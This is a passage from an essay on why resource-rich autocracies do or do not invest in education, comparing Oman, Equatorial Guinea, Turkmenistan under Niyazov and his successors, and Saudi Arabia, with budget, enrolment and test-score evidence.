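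Nine countries is a small basis for a general rule, and much depends on how researchers code the threats. Oman's rebellion changed category because of a conference, although many of the same guerrillas kept fighting in the same mountains. Experts looking back may also rate a movement as more dangerous if they know the government made large concessions to it. When Eibl and Hertog separated leftist movements from religious and right-wing ones, the main result held only for the leftists. They had too few religious and right-wing cases to be sure, but a movement that demands redistribution may well push a ruler to invest in schools more than one that demands religious law.

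Rulers may also have copied their neighbours. Every Arabian oil monarchy faced Arab nationalist or leftist agitation after the Second World War, and Eibl and Hertog found that rulers expanded welfare in response, even where there was no colonial presence or palace coup. Those cases support the theory, but they are not independent, because the rulers watched the same monarchies fall and could see what the others were building. Eibl and Hertog therefore repeated the global test without the Middle East, and again with only the first threatened country in each region. The main findings largely held. They also held among governments that did not rely on foreign support, which partly answers the objection about Britain.

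Eibl and Hertog said that their design could not test whether oil-rich rulers neglect their people when nobody threatens them. That question matters if, as some claim, AI would remove the threat of revolt. Equatorial Guinea, where Teodoro Obiang built far less, is a useful comparison because the question remains untested.

### After the rebels had gone

Oman's leftist movements, which had prompted the government to expand schooling, had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but most of the expansion came afterwards. The number of schools rose from 207 in 1975/76 to 588 in 1985 and 1,040 in 2010, according to Oxford Business Group's *With enrolment on the rise, the new focus is reforming standards*. By 2021/22, public and private schools had 898,000 pupils, about a fifth of the population, according to the Oman Observer's *School students represent 20% of total population*.

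Eibl and Hertog explain this by arguing that welfare is hard to take away. Parents come to expect schools, and closing them would give the opposition a cause. The government also gained economic reasons to educate people. Oxford Business Group names two: oil and gas cannot support the economy forever, and Omanis could replace foreign workers. Foreigners held 70% of private-sector jobs outside farming and fishing in 1975, so trained citizens had many jobs to take over. The government therefore continued to have a use for its citizens' labour, even though it needed their taxes less than most governments do.

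Unrest returned in 2011, when protesters in several Omani towns demanded jobs and an end to corruption. *When power grows out of the oil barrel* (Guthrie, 2019) describes how most Gulf governments answered the Arab Spring with cash and energy subsidies. Qaboos promised 50,000 government jobs and a benefit for the unemployed. The state, which had earlier co-opted Omanis through schooling, was now trying to do so by offering work to the people it had educated.

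After oil prices fell in 2014, governments across the region began taking back some benefits. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) reports energy researcher Jim Krane's finding that citizens largely accepted subsidy cuts and new taxes without demanding democracy. This suggests that rulers can withdraw more than the theory of lock-in implies, at least for cheap fuel.

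Qaboos died in 2020, and his successor, Sultan Haitham, has kept schools a high priority. Oman's Ministry of Finance, in *A Guide to the State's General Budget for the Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), allocates 2,109 million rials to education, or nearly 18% of public spending. It plans to open 22 new schools and recruit 4,000 teachers. Fuel subsidies, which cost 730 million rials in 2022, when oil was expensive, have fallen to 35 million.

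The guide is itself an information investment. Said published no budget, and in the mid-1970s the government's population estimate was almost twice the one derived from United Nations data. But publishing accounts is much less risky for a ruler than allowing a free press.

Oil and gas still provide 67% of the government's revenue. Oman now taxes company profits and consumer spending, but the 2026 budget includes no tax on wages. An Omani who earns more because of a better education therefore pays only a little more tax, mostly value-added tax, but the government still funds the schools.

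## Equatorial Guinea since the discovery of oil

Equatorial Guinea, a small Spanish-speaking country in Central Africa, has earned about as much oil rent per person as Oman, but primary school enrolment fell as the country grew rich. The share of primary-age children out of school rose from 33% before the oil money arrived to 42% in 2012, when national income peaked.

### From foreign aid to oil

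Francisco Macías Nguema became president when Spain left in 1968. He closed all newspapers, outlawed private education, banned the collection of statistics and prohibited the word "intellectual". His nephew Teodoro Obiang, who still rules today, overthrew him in 1979. By then a third of the 300,000 inhabitants had fled and most secondary schools had shut. Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven* (2017), a study of health and education spending under Obiang, puts the death toll under Macías at 20,000 or more.

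Obiang reopened the schools, but the country stayed poor. In 1991, when oil production began, national income was $132 million, or $330 per person. Foreign aid had reached $70 million the year before, so the state already depended largely on outside money. The boom came after 1995, when Mobil discovered the much larger Zafiro field. The government collected about $45 billion from oil and gas between 2000 and 2013, and GDP reached $19 billion in 2012, or about $24,000 per person.

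### What the budget paid for

In 1997 the government promised to spend 40% of its budget on social services, including 15% on education and science. It did not publish what it spent on each service, so Human Rights Watch relied mainly on figures for 2008 and 2011. In 2008, education received $60 million (2% of spending) and health $90 million (3%). In 2011, education received about $140 million (3%) and health $92 million (2%). Countries with similar incomes spent about 14% on each, and none of the roughly 45 in the comparison spent less than 5% on either.

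Poorer African governments also spent a larger share of their budgets on education. The World Bank put education at 7% of Equatorial Guinea's public spending for 2004 to 2008, well above the figure for 2008 alone. Uganda and Tanzania spent 30%, and Ghana spent 25%.

The government spent about 80% of its budget on capital projects, compared with a quarter to a third in most countries. The projects included some hospitals and a university campus, but in 2011 half of capital spending went to airports, roads and urban infrastructure, and only 3% to health and education together. By June of that year the government had spent over $80 million on sport, and $60 million on health, education and drinking water projects combined.

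A budget rule contributed to this imbalance. According to the World Bank, the government reserved oil revenue for physical investment and used taxes for running costs, so that future generations would benefit from the oil. The rule counted school buildings as investment and teachers' pay as a running cost. Between 2009 and 2013 the government received about $4 billion a year from oil and gas and only $400 million from everything else. It did not follow the rule strictly, but to the extent that it did, teachers' pay depended on the little it collected in taxes.

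### Why building paid better than teaching

Construction also enriched the people who approved it. A company certificate obtained by Human Rights Watch lists Obiang as the owner of 75% of Abayak, a construction and property firm, with his wife holding 15% and his eldest son, Teodorin, 10%. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Abayak held the country's only licence to import cement.

A former employee of General Works, once one of the largest builders in the country, told US investigators that Teodorin allegedly profited from inflated contracts while he was a minister. If a project cost $2 million, he would tell the company to bill the government $10 million and pay him the difference. At the salaries the World Bank reported in 2010, that $8 million would have paid about 2,900 certified teachers for a year, in a country with around 3,500 primary school teachers.

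Teodorin, now vice president, has maintained that his money came from legitimate businesses. In a 2006 affidavit, he argued that ministers could lawfully bid for public contracts alongside foreign firms, so that "a cabinet minister ends up with a sizeable part of the contract price". Common Dreams (2009), reposting a Human Rights Watch statement, put his personal spending from 2004 to 2006 at $43.45 million, slightly more than the government spent on education in 2005. Saadoun, writing for Human Rights Watch, reports that a French court later convicted him in absentia of laundering over $120 million.

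Salaries offer officials fewer opportunities to embezzle than construction does. Officials can add invented teachers to a payroll, but each one brings in only a few hundred dollars a month. A motorway has no obvious correct price, and a single project can cost more than a year of schooling for the whole country. The government spent €580 million on Sipopo, an enclave of villas and conference facilities built for a week-long African Union summit in 2011. This was several times its education spending in 2011.

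The education budget favoured buildings and universities. More than half of the 2008 total went on capital projects, and nearly half of the rest on scholarships abroad and sports federations. The state spent $410 per primary pupil and $11,435 per student in higher education. A later programme, "Education for All", devoted 64% of its money to higher education and 1% to teaching.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would expect an autocrat to favour primary schools instead. But a US Senate investigation found that many, and perhaps all, of the students on scholarships funded by oil companies were children or relatives of officials. If state scholarships went to similar people, they were more a private reward for the ruling coalition than a public good.

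### What happened in the schools

Half of the children who started primary school never finished. In 2011, 12% left school for good after first grade, and another 24% repeated it. One education specialist described first-grade classes with pupils aged 6 to 14. In 2012, 57% of primary pupils were in the right grade for their age, down ten percentage points from 2000.

In 2015, 332 of 857 schools had no latrines and 600 had no electricity, according to government figures. The World Bank's 2010 review found that about 40% of teachers were "volunteers" whom parents paid directly. The share of primary teachers with the required training did rise, from 30% in 2008 to about half in 2011, largely through a programme with the oil company Hess, which paid for it and deducted the cost from what it owed the government.

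Only six countries had a larger share of children out of primary school than Equatorial Guinea in 2012, and most of those were war-torn. The country scored about the same as Ghana and Zambia on the United Nations Human Development Index, although its income per person was more than five times theirs.

Families still valued education. By 2015, more than half of pupils attended private schools. One father paid for private schooling even though he could not afford the gas to boil his family's drinking water.

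Eibl and Hertog, comparing the country with Oman, reported that infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand between 1971 and 2010. These figures probably cover all deaths before the age of five, since a 2011 household survey found 113 such deaths per thousand births and 65 infant deaths. The comparison with Oman is also somewhat unfair because Equatorial Guinea had no oil income for the first 20 years of that period. A fairer test starts in 1995. Over the next 20 years, deaths before the age of five fell by 45% in Equatorial Guinea and by 52% in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, even though the region was poorer.

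### The missing statistics

The government released no budget information until 2015, and then only general figures. These raised its budget openness score from 0 to 4 out of 100, while the world average was 45.

Even the size of the population is uncertain. International agencies estimated 845,000 people for 2015, while the government counted 1.2 million that year after claiming 1.6 million in 2012. The International Monetary Fund's country page, *Republic of Equatorial Guinea*, now gives 1.683 million. If the government's 2012 figure was right, income per person at the peak was about $12,000, half the usual estimate. The neglect would then look less extreme relative to income, but the school enrolment rate would be lower, because the same number of pupils would be a smaller share of all children.

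The national statistics office reported that poverty fell from 77% in 2006 to 44% in 2011. The IMF published the figures without reservations, but one of its staff told Human Rights Watch that he and UN agencies had agreed the data had "significant methodological weaknesses".

Without reliable information, citizens cannot tell whether the government has kept its promises, or even what it owes them. The law makes public primary school free, but every parent and educator Human Rights Watch asked about fees said that schools charged them. Human Rights Watch could not obtain a copy of the education law. Lenders cannot easily judge whether the government can repay them. An IMF adviser said that nobody knew how much revenue the government collected or where the money went.

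Without detailed accounts, Obiang knows less about his own officials, but such accounts would also expose his family's businesses. He has used the lack of data to accuse critics of relying on outdated figures. Weak administration explains some of the gaps in the data, but the government also resisted joining an IMF data standard for years. By the time it joined in 2016, Eritrea was the only other country in sub-Saharan Africa that had not.

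### The government's defence

Obiang argues that a modern economy needs infrastructure first. His government's Horizon 2020 plan, drawn up in 2007, aimed to make the country an emerging economy by 2020. The first phase was supposed to build infrastructure and human capital, and the second to develop industries such as farming, fishing and tourism.

The construction did change the country, which had 60 kilometres of paved road before the boom and more than 2,000 afterwards. The government built or repaired 62 primary schools and 65 clinics and hospitals in a decade. Maternal deaths fell by about two-thirds between 1995 and 2015, to well below the regional average.

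But the other industries did not develop as planned. The IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea Third Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026) reports that the economy is smaller than in 2005 and output outside oil and gas is about the same as in 2011. It cites limited investment in education and health as one cause.

### Was oil the cause?

Macías left Obiang very few teachers and doctors, which helps explain why the schools started badly, but not why some services deteriorated after the country became rich. An aid worker told Human Rights Watch that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had supported vaccinations in the 1990s but withdrew its funding when oil money arrived, expecting the government to take over. The government did not, and the reported share of infants vaccinated against tuberculosis fell from 99% in 1997 to 35% in 2015.

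The government could also have hired teachers from abroad, as Oman did. Equatorial Guinea staffed two modern hospitals almost entirely with foreigners, but most citizens could not afford the hospitals' fees.

Low state capacity probably does not explain why ministries failed to spend the education money they had. The 2010 budget approved $124 million for education projects, but by the end of March the government expected to spend only $44 million. Over the same period, its forecast for airports, roads and urban infrastructure rose from $756 million to nearly $1.5 billion, which suggests that it could also have built more schools.

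However, corruption was well established before the discovery of oil. In the 1980s, just as a World Bank project was about to offer farmers loans, the government took over the best cocoa farms and gave them to members of the elite. Oil greatly increased the sums involved and made foreign donors less important. This history fits Karl's emphasis on political arrangements.

Obiang has also not faced an organised opposition, the kind of threat that Eibl and Hertog think makes oil-rich rulers generous. He has feared a coup, and in 2012 he said he was building a new capital, Oyala, in the jungle because the government centres on the coast were vulnerable to one. The IMF expected Oyala to take about half of public investment in 2016. Schools offer little protection against a few armed men, so his fear led to more construction instead. Macías's terror may have contributed to both the lack of organised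 opposition and the lack of schools, so it is hard to say how much the lack of opposition itself matters.

When people protested, the government used force. In 2015, after the oil price fell, it cut university scholarships by 60%, and police used tear gas to disperse the student demonstrations that followed and arrested about 100 people. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A Political Economy of Human Rights*, argued that a ruler risks less by repressing citizens when his revenue does not depend on them, and found that states with more oil income violated basic rights more. Equatorial Guinea fits that pattern under Obiang, but Macías, who had no oil revenue, killed far more people.

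### Policy as the oil runs out

Oil and gas production has been declining since 2012, so the government increasingly needs other revenue. The IMF's 2024 figures, converted into dollars, can be compared with Human Rights Watch's figures for 2011.

| | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $4.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Oil and gas share of revenue | 92% | 81% |
| Capital share of spending | 82% | 32% |
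| Social spending | $232 million | $233 million |
| Social share of spending | 5% | 10% |

Social spending's share of the budget doubled because the rest of the budget shrank. The two social spending totals are not fully comparable. The first covers health and education, including buildings. The second leaves out buildings and university scholarships, adds social protection, water and sanitation, and does not show education separately. Even so, there is little sign that the government has put much more money into people.

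The IMF has prompted the government's changes at least as much as taxpayers have. In June 2024 the IMF began a monitoring programme, which provides no money but could lead to a loan. The government agreed to a minimum level of social spending, which it has met, and made school buses free. It also published its oil contracts. But it refused to publish officials' asset declarations, although a 2021 law requires it to, according to the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea Staff Report for the 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). The IMF extended the programme by a year and accepted instead an audited report on payments from oil companies, due in April 2026.

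The programme was still running that September, according to the Government of Equatorial Guinea's *Tesorería y el Fondo Monetario Internacional evalúan la implementación de las principales* (2026). Diarra's *Equatorial Guinea Budget Passes at US$1.9B* (2026) reported that the Chamber of Deputies passed a 2027 budget of about $1.9 billion in October, with oil income still falling. Work on the new capital continues, according to Diarra's *Equatorial Guinea Explained 2026* (2026).

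The need for non-oil revenue has so far given the government little financial reason to educate people. In 2024, taxes on incomes and profits outside the oil sector made up only about 4% of government revenue. The IMF expects that share to rise to about 12% by 2030, but children who start school now will not be earning by then, and Obiang, who is already in his eighties, may no longer be in power when they are.

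## Turkmenistan under Niyazov and his successors

Turkmenistan, which has some of the world's largest gas fields, left the Soviet Union in 1991 with free schooling for every child and adult literacy close to 99%. Over the next 15 years its first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, shortened almost every stage of education. His cuts need a different explanation from the shortage of schools under Sultan Said and Obiang, who started with few and built too few, because Niyazov already had the buildings and the teachers.

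### What Niyazov cut

The government cut school from ten years to nine and replaced university courses of up to five years with two years of teaching followed by two years of work. Clement and Kataeva (2018), in *The Transformation of Higher Education in Turkmenistan*, add that vocational courses fell from three years to one and that the government abolished evening and correspondence degrees in 1995. The government also closed the Academy of Sciences and its research institutes, which ended postgraduate study. In 2005 Niyazov ordered rural libraries to close, reportedly on the grounds that ordinary Turkmens did not read.

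The best-supported date for the school cut is 1993, though published dates run as late as 2003. Clement and Kataeva tie the cut to Niyazov's 1993 education programme, Bilim ("education"), and *University Entrance Numbers to Fall*, from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), dates the start of the programme to May. International Crisis Group's *Turkmenistan after Niyazov* (2007) counted 13 years of ruinous "reforms", which points to about the same time. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, put the cut in 2003. That date may come from confusion with a decree of that June, which made school-leavers work for two years before they could enter university. AACRAO's *Turkmenistan* (2013), a notice for American university admissions staff, put the cut in 1996, which may be when the shorter curriculum reached the classroom.

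The work requirement was hard to meet because estimates put unemployment at 40% in towns and 60% in the countryside. Clement and Kataeva describe medical students who spent their placements mopping hospital floors. Studying abroad did not help, because the government stopped recognising foreign degrees in 2003 or 2004. According to AACRAO, the ban covered degrees received since 1993. Many graduates of foreign universities therefore stayed abroad.

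The number of university students fell from 41,800 in 1990 to about 17,000 in 2000, while the number of institutions rose from 9 to 16. The average institution shrank from about 4,600 students to about 1,000. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain the drop in enrollment, because in the late 1980s Turkmenistan had 301 applicants for every 100 university places, compared with 192 across the Soviet Union.

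Basic schooling suffered less. Niyazov made it shorter and more crowded, but more children than ever attended. According to Turkmen Initiative for Human Rights figures cited by Crisis Group, the number of schools fell from 1,800 at independence to 1,705 in 2006, while the number of pupils grew from 700,000 to a million. The average school grew from about 390 pupils to about 590.

### The president's book

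Niyazov published the *Ruhnama* ("Book of the Spirit") in 2001 and a second volume in 2004. The book mixed Turkmen history, moral guidance and his own life story. It became compulsory at every level of education, and people had to pass a test on it to get a driving licence or a state job. According to Clement and Kataeva, it wholly or partly replaced history, social studies, philosophy and geography.

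Pupils studied the *Ruhnama* for one hour a week in second grade and two hours in eighth, but the education ministry encouraged teachers to bring it into every subject. On one history examination card, 26 of the 57 questions were about state ideology. Each ninth-grade biology card had two questions, one of which was always about Niyazov's ideas. On one card, the questions were about earthworms and his wise sayings on plants. In a mathematics exercise, pupils had to work out the length of a *Ruhnama* chapter that had 16 more pages than a 60-page chapter.

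The mathematics exercise still taught addition, but the biology cards did more harm because praise for the president took half the space that would have gone to biology. Ceremonies also took time away from study. A former aid worker told Crisis Group that students left university with no knowledge and were "just used to dancing and putting up bunting".

Teachers also had to prove their loyalty. IWPR's *Turkmenistan* describes new pay grades that they could reach only by publishing newspaper articles praising Niyazov. The country had two daily newspapers, and teachers besieged their offices with articles and offers of money. Teachers also had to take an exam on Niyazov's writings and on the country. One junior school teacher failed because she did not know how much gas Turkmenistan produced in a year.

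### Gas money and the school budget

A shortage of money could help explain the first cuts to schools. In the 1990s Turkmenistan depended on pipelines through Russia to export its gas, and customers such as Ukraine often paid late or in goods. A dispute with Russia then stopped most gas exports from 1997 until early 1999.

In 1993, when Niyazov cut a year from schooling, he also introduced an extensive system of subsidies, according to *Turkmenistan* (Bohr, 2016). The state gave people free gas, electricity, water and salt. He was still willing to spend money to keep people quiet, but he spent it on household bills instead of the tenth year of school. *Educational Reforms in Turkmenistan* (Horák, 2013) noted that only the Baltic states and Georgia had so far replaced the Soviet pattern of 11 school years. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which were poorer and had nothing like Turkmenistan's gas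 income, had therefore kept a longer education than Niyazov offered.

Lack of money explains the later cuts even less well. Niyazov imposed the work requirement and cancelled foreign degrees between 2001 and 2006, while oil and gas revenues rose substantially. Over the same period, Turkmenistan fell from 83rd to 105th on the United Nations Human Development Index, although some of that drop may reflect countries being added to the ranking.

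Niyazov blamed the cost of teachers, telling his cabinet that they "were eating up" most of the government's budget. IWPR found this hard to understand, since education spending had been shrinking for over a decade. One possible explanation is that most of the gas money never entered the budget. It went into special funds that Niyazov and a few senior ministers controlled and used to pay for monuments and personal luxuries. Teachers could therefore take a large share of the official budget and still cost little compared with what the state earned. In December 2005 Niyazov proposed that local governments, most of which had very little money, pay for education instead.

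The gas industry needed engineers, but the government could hire them from abroad. Crisis Group reports that technical workers of all kinds, including those in oil and gas, tended to be foreigners as the Soviet-educated generation approached retirement. Beblawi described the same rentier pattern in the Gulf, but Gulf rulers were expanding their schools at the time.

Nation-building explains some of Niyazov's education policies that gas wealth does not. A 1990 law made Turkmen the official language, and in 1993 Niyazov announced a switch from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet. Textbooks still included Lenin's works, so any new government would have replaced them. Niyazov went further, closing most schools that taught in Russian, Uzbek or Kazakh. In IWPR's *Niazov Takes Students Back to 'Middle Ages'*, he asks why the state university should teach Russian when only 3.5% of the population was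 Russian.

These policies drove out many specialists who did not speak Turkmen, and many teachers and professors lost their jobs. That left fewer people to teach the upper years. Nation-building explains the new language and history better than it explains the missing year of school, because a government that wants to create a nation has no obvious reason to shorten children's schooling. Gas income probably did not cause the cuts by itself, but it meant that Niyazov lost little revenue by making them.

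### The reversal from 2007

Niyazov died in December 2006, and Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, the deputy prime minister who had overseen education since 2001, succeeded him. Four days after his election in February 2007, Berdimuhamedov signed a decree restoring the tenth year of school. In 2013 he extended school to 12 years, starting at age six.

| | End of the Soviet period | Under Niyazov | After 2007 |
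|---|---|---|---|
| Length of school | 10 years | 9 years | 10 years from 2007, 12 from 2013 |
| Length of university teaching | Up to 5 years | 2 years | 5 years, or 6 for medicine |
| University students | 41,800 (1990) | 16,600 (2000) | 25,600 (2011) |
| Academy of Sciences | Open | Closed | Reopened |
| Foreign degrees | Recognised | Void from 2003 or 2004 | Recognised again from 2011, after a test |

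Teachers received a 40% pay rise, and their annual hours fell from 1,250 to 850. Even so, in 2014/15 universities had room for only about 7% of the 100,000 young people who left school each year.

Teaching improved less than the rules on schooling did. Horák found that the government had added school years without providing textbooks or guidance for them, so the highest classes often repeated earlier lessons. Many experienced teachers had gone, and their replacements had trained under the two-year system. The government announced 114 new schools in 2012, but the building contracts seemed extremely overpriced, as such contracts had been in Equatorial Guinea. According to an education ministry official in IWPR's *Limited Progress in Turkmen Education*, 90% of university entrants paid a bribe to get in.

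The *Ruhnama*'s role in education shrank slowly. The state dropped it from school-leaving examinations in 2011, but still required people with foreign degrees to pass a test on it before recognising their qualifications. By then pupils were studying books by Berdimuhamedov, and his portrait had replaced Niyazov's in new textbooks.

Neither a need for taxes nor a revolt easily explains the reversal, since gas still made up about 90% of exports and the opposition was weak and mostly in exile. Crisis Group thought the new leaders wanted to keep discontent over the country's hidden crises from becoming open dissent. Bohr saw the rise in student numbers as a sign that the government recognized the need for more technical professionals. Both reasons had existed under Niyazov, who ignored them, and the policy changed when a new ruler took power, as in Oman.

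Access to information expanded much less than schooling did. Berdimuhamedov had promised internet access to every citizen, and the first internet café opened in the capital, Ashgabat, the day after his school decree. But nine years later Bohr found that Turkmenistan still had one of the lowest rates of internet use in the world, with slow and unreliable connections. The government owned nearly all the media and published almost nothing about its spending. Berdimuhamedov's son Serdar became president in 2022, and in 2025 the state still controlled internet access, blocked most foreign social networks, and tried to stop people from using software to get around the blocks.

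### Schools that teach obedience

Niyazov's schools make more sense if the purpose of a school is to make people easier to govern rather than more productive. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, argues in *Raised to Obey* (2024) that this was the main reason states created mass primary education. According to a passage Kling quotes in *Obedience School*, mass violence leads elites to conclude that repression and concessions alone cannot prevent disorder, so they turn to children, whom they consider easier to mould than adults.

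Her first piece of evidence is that state primary schooling usually came before democracy. In 33 European and Latin American countries, central governments began to fund, manage or regulate primary schools on average 107 years before the country became a democracy. Worldwide, countries that became democratic already had about 70% of children in primary school just before the transition. Enrolment did not then rise any faster than in countries that stayed undemocratic. Democracy did expand primary schooling where most children had lacked it, but this was the case in only about a quarter of the countries that democratised. Elsewhere, new democracies expanded secondary schools instead.

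Paglayan then tested whether internal conflict led to more schooling, using enrolment figures for 40 European and Latin American countries from 1828 to 2015. She compared countries before and after their first civil war in the data with countries that had not had one. Twelve of the wars took place under undemocratic governments. In those countries, primary enrolment averaged 20% before the war, and 20 years after the war began it was 11.2 percentage points higher than the comparison predicts. The result did not depend on wars that brought liberals to power, and banking crises had no similar effect. However, 12 wars is a small number, and countries recovering from war may have differed from the others in ways the data do not show. Enrolment also depends on whether parents send their children to school, not only on what the state provides.

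Three countries show how fear could lead states to provide schooling. Prussia made primary schooling compulsory in the countryside in 1763, at the end of the Seven Years War. Frederick II had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war and after a series of peasant revolts, although historians have often treated the 1763 decree as a response to the war. He wanted rural children to learn enough religion and morality not to steal or murder, but warned that if they learned "too much" they would rush off to the cities to become clerks.

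In France, workers and peasants rioted between 1830 and 1832, and some of the National Guard joined them instead of suppressing them. In 1833 the education minister, François Guizot, won approval for a law that required towns to maintain a primary school and imposed a curriculum of moral and religious instruction. France was at peace with its neighbours. Enrolment rose from 32% in 1832 to 71% by the end of the regime in 1848.

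Chile offers the most detailed test. Its Congress rejected national school bills in 1843 and 1849. In 1859 rebels in the northern mining province of Atacama raised an army that at first outnumbered the government's by four to one. After defeating them, President Manuel Montt told Congress that the masses had "evil passions" and that schools should correct their bad habits. Congress passed a national primary education law the next year. The government put it into effect in 1863, and enrolment rose from 12.3% to 19% over the following decade.

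The government concentrated new schools in Atacama. Using a synthetic control, Paglayan estimated that the province would have had 26% fewer state primary schools without the rebellion. Neighbouring Coquimbo was also a mining province and had also rebelled, but it gave in quickly and gained few new schools, so the needs of the mines do not explain the difference. The schools were also a poor concession to the rebels, because the curriculum was full of Catholic teaching and the rebels wanted the Church kept out of state affairs.

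### Schools that prepare for war

Foreign military threats can also lead governments to educate their people. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) studied European countries over the last 150 years and a larger group of countries since the Second World War, and found that countries invested more in education when they faced military threats. Democratic institutions were associated with less investment in education, which fits Paglayan's finding that autocracies built many of the first school systems. But democracies responded more strongly to threats than autocracies did.

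Countries that are already investing in schools might also be more likely to start conflicts, so Aghion and colleagues looked separately at rivalries in each country's immediate neighbourhood, which it has less power to choose, and the pattern remained. The two motives can be hard to separate. Prussia, for example, had both rebellious peasants and dangerous neighbours.

Turkmenistan faced neither mass rebellion nor a pressing foreign threat. It had declared permanent neutrality, and Niyazov let his army decay. Crisis Group describes soldiers working as street sweepers, cotton pickers, bakers and nurses, and suggests that he may have kept the army weak so that it could not overthrow him. He relied instead on much better-funded security services. A ruler who uses his army this way has little military reason to teach subjects like physics, and one with an automated army might have even less.

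### How much to teach, and what

The motives for schooling predict different kinds of education.

| Motive | How much schooling | What schools teach |
|---|---|---|
| Productive workers and future taxes | As many years as raise earnings enough to repay the cost | Reading, mathematics, science and trades |
| Loyalty | Basic schooling for nearly every child, with higher levels for a few | Obedience, official history and the ruler's ideas |
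| Military strength | Basic schooling for nearly every recruit, with technical training for some | A common language, patriotism and useful skills |

Niyazov's schools mostly fit the second row. He kept basic schooling for a growing number of children, cut the university places that Bueno de Mesquita and Downs considered dangerous to an autocrat, and filled lessons with his own book, the *Ruhnama*. But the aim of instilling loyalty does not fully explain why he removed a year of school, since he could have used a tenth year to teach the book too. He probably saw little value in the skills students would have gained that year. Paglayan's theory is also about why governments expand schools after a revolt, so it does not directly predict what a ruler will do when the school system is already complete and there are no rebels.

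The table also shows why enrolment is a poor measure of whether a government wants capable citizens. Across the countries with comparable test results, Paglayan found almost no relationship between young people's average years of schooling and pupils' mathematics scores (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is perfect). Two governments can therefore put the same number of children in school and teach them very different amounts.

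Matus (2025), in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, accepts that Paglayan has shown a link between primary schooling and the politics of order, but objects that her account gives teachers, parents and pupils almost no influence. Czech-language schools in the Austro-Hungarian Empire helped to revive a national culture that the empire had not meant to promote, and Romanian teachers resisted their government's reforms. Paglayan also relies on official records, which are less likely to include pupils' jokes and quiet evasions. This is a fair criticism of a history of schooling, but it does less to weaken her argument about why governments built schools, because she does not claim that the lessons worked.

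People in Turkmenistan also found ways around the official lessons. Teachers applauded Niyazov's reforms in public but privately called his "Golden Generation" of pupils the "Lost Generation". Parents paid about $50 for ten-week courses in English or computing, and after 2007 some paid bribes to get their children into the few remaining Russian-language classes. Horák found that many students who managed to study abroad arrived badly prepared but still became excellent students. Most did not appear to return home.

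## Saudi Arabia's schools and the state payroll

Saudi Arabia sends nearly all its children to school, but in 2025 its 15-year-olds did about as well in science as pupils in Mexico and Brazil, which are much poorer. A common explanation is that for decades a diploma led to a government job whether or not its holder had learned much. Since 2016 the government has tried to move citizens into private work, and since 2018 it has taxed what they spend. The government therefore began to want skilled workers after most of its schools had been built.

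### Schools without taxpayers

The state opened its first schools for girls in 1960, despite protests in some conservative towns. Common estimates put literacy at about 15% for men and 2% for women in 1970, and at 73% and 48% in 1990. Almost all young Saudis can now read. Oil paid for the expansion, and citizens still pay no tax on their wages. Eibl and Hertog would add that the monarchy, like its neighbours, faced nationalist and leftist agitation when it began expanding schooling.

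Education no longer takes an unusually large part of the budget. In 2015 the government planned to spend 217 billion riyals on it, a quarter of all spending. For 2026, Argaam's *Budget* lists 202 billion, or 15%. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports 195 billion ($52 billion) for 2027, or 14% of planned spending. That is about 3.7% of GDP, below the 1997 world average of almost 5%.

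War explains some of the recent squeeze. After the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the government spent 123 billion riyals more than planned, partly on food stockpiles and faster military programmes. Oil output in the first nine months fell to 7.9 million barrels a day, from 9.3 million a year earlier, but high prices kept revenue slightly above budget. For 2027 the government cut education by 5% and raised military spending by 3%, to 263 billion riyals. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) reports that on the day the cabinet approved the budget, the coalition fighting Yemen's Houthis announced that a tower in Riyadh's financial centre had been attacked.

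Even so, most of the Saudi budget goes on running costs such as salaries. Capital projects take about 13% of spending, compared with about 80% in Equatorial Guinea during the boom.

### What 15-year-olds know

The best recent evidence on learning comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The science scores below are from the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

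| Country | Science score | Compared with Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 490 | Roughly similar income per person |
| Portugal | 482 | Roughly similar income per person |
| United Arab Emirates | 458 | Gulf oil exporter |
| Viet Nam | 457 | Much poorer |
| Qatar | 434 | Gulf gas exporter |
| Saudi Arabia | 413 | |
| Jordan | 407 | Much poorer, with almost no oil |

The OECD average was 482, 69 points above the Saudi average. Pupils of about this age typically gain 20 points in a year of school, so the gap is equivalent to more than three years of schooling, although the OECD warns against applying that conversion mechanically to gaps between countries. Basic proficiency starts at 410, which suggests that around half of Saudi pupils have not reached it.

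That is still an improvement on 2018, when only 38% of pupils reached the basic level, according to the OECD's *Saudi Arabia* (2019). The average science score rose by 23 points between 2022 and 2025, one of the largest gains anywhere. Mathematics rose by 16 points between 2018 and 2022, while reading fell by 17, as The National (2023) reported. Over the next three years mathematics rose by one point and reading by five, which left reading about 12 points below its 2018 level. الغزال's *السعودية تكسر التراجع العالمي في PISA* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Watan, puts the 2025 scores at 390 in mathematics and 387 in reading. Saudi pupils have moved closer to the OECD average in reading since 2022, mainly because that average fell.

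Younger children also do poorly. Saudi averages in the latest rounds of TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science, and PIRLS, which tests reading in primary school, were well below 500, the midpoint of both scales.

Family background could explain some of the gap, since many pupils have grandparents who never went to school. But when the OECD compared pupils from similar social backgrounds in 2022, those in Estonia and Japan still scored higher than those in Saudi Arabia.

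### Oil money and the quality of teaching

*More Oil, Less Quality of Education?*, a 2017 paper by the economists Mohammad Reza Farzanegan and Marcel Thum, tested whether this pattern holds across countries. It found that oil-dependent countries spent more per pupil than other countries but had worse schools. It concluded that Gylfason's finding of underspending no longer held in newer data.

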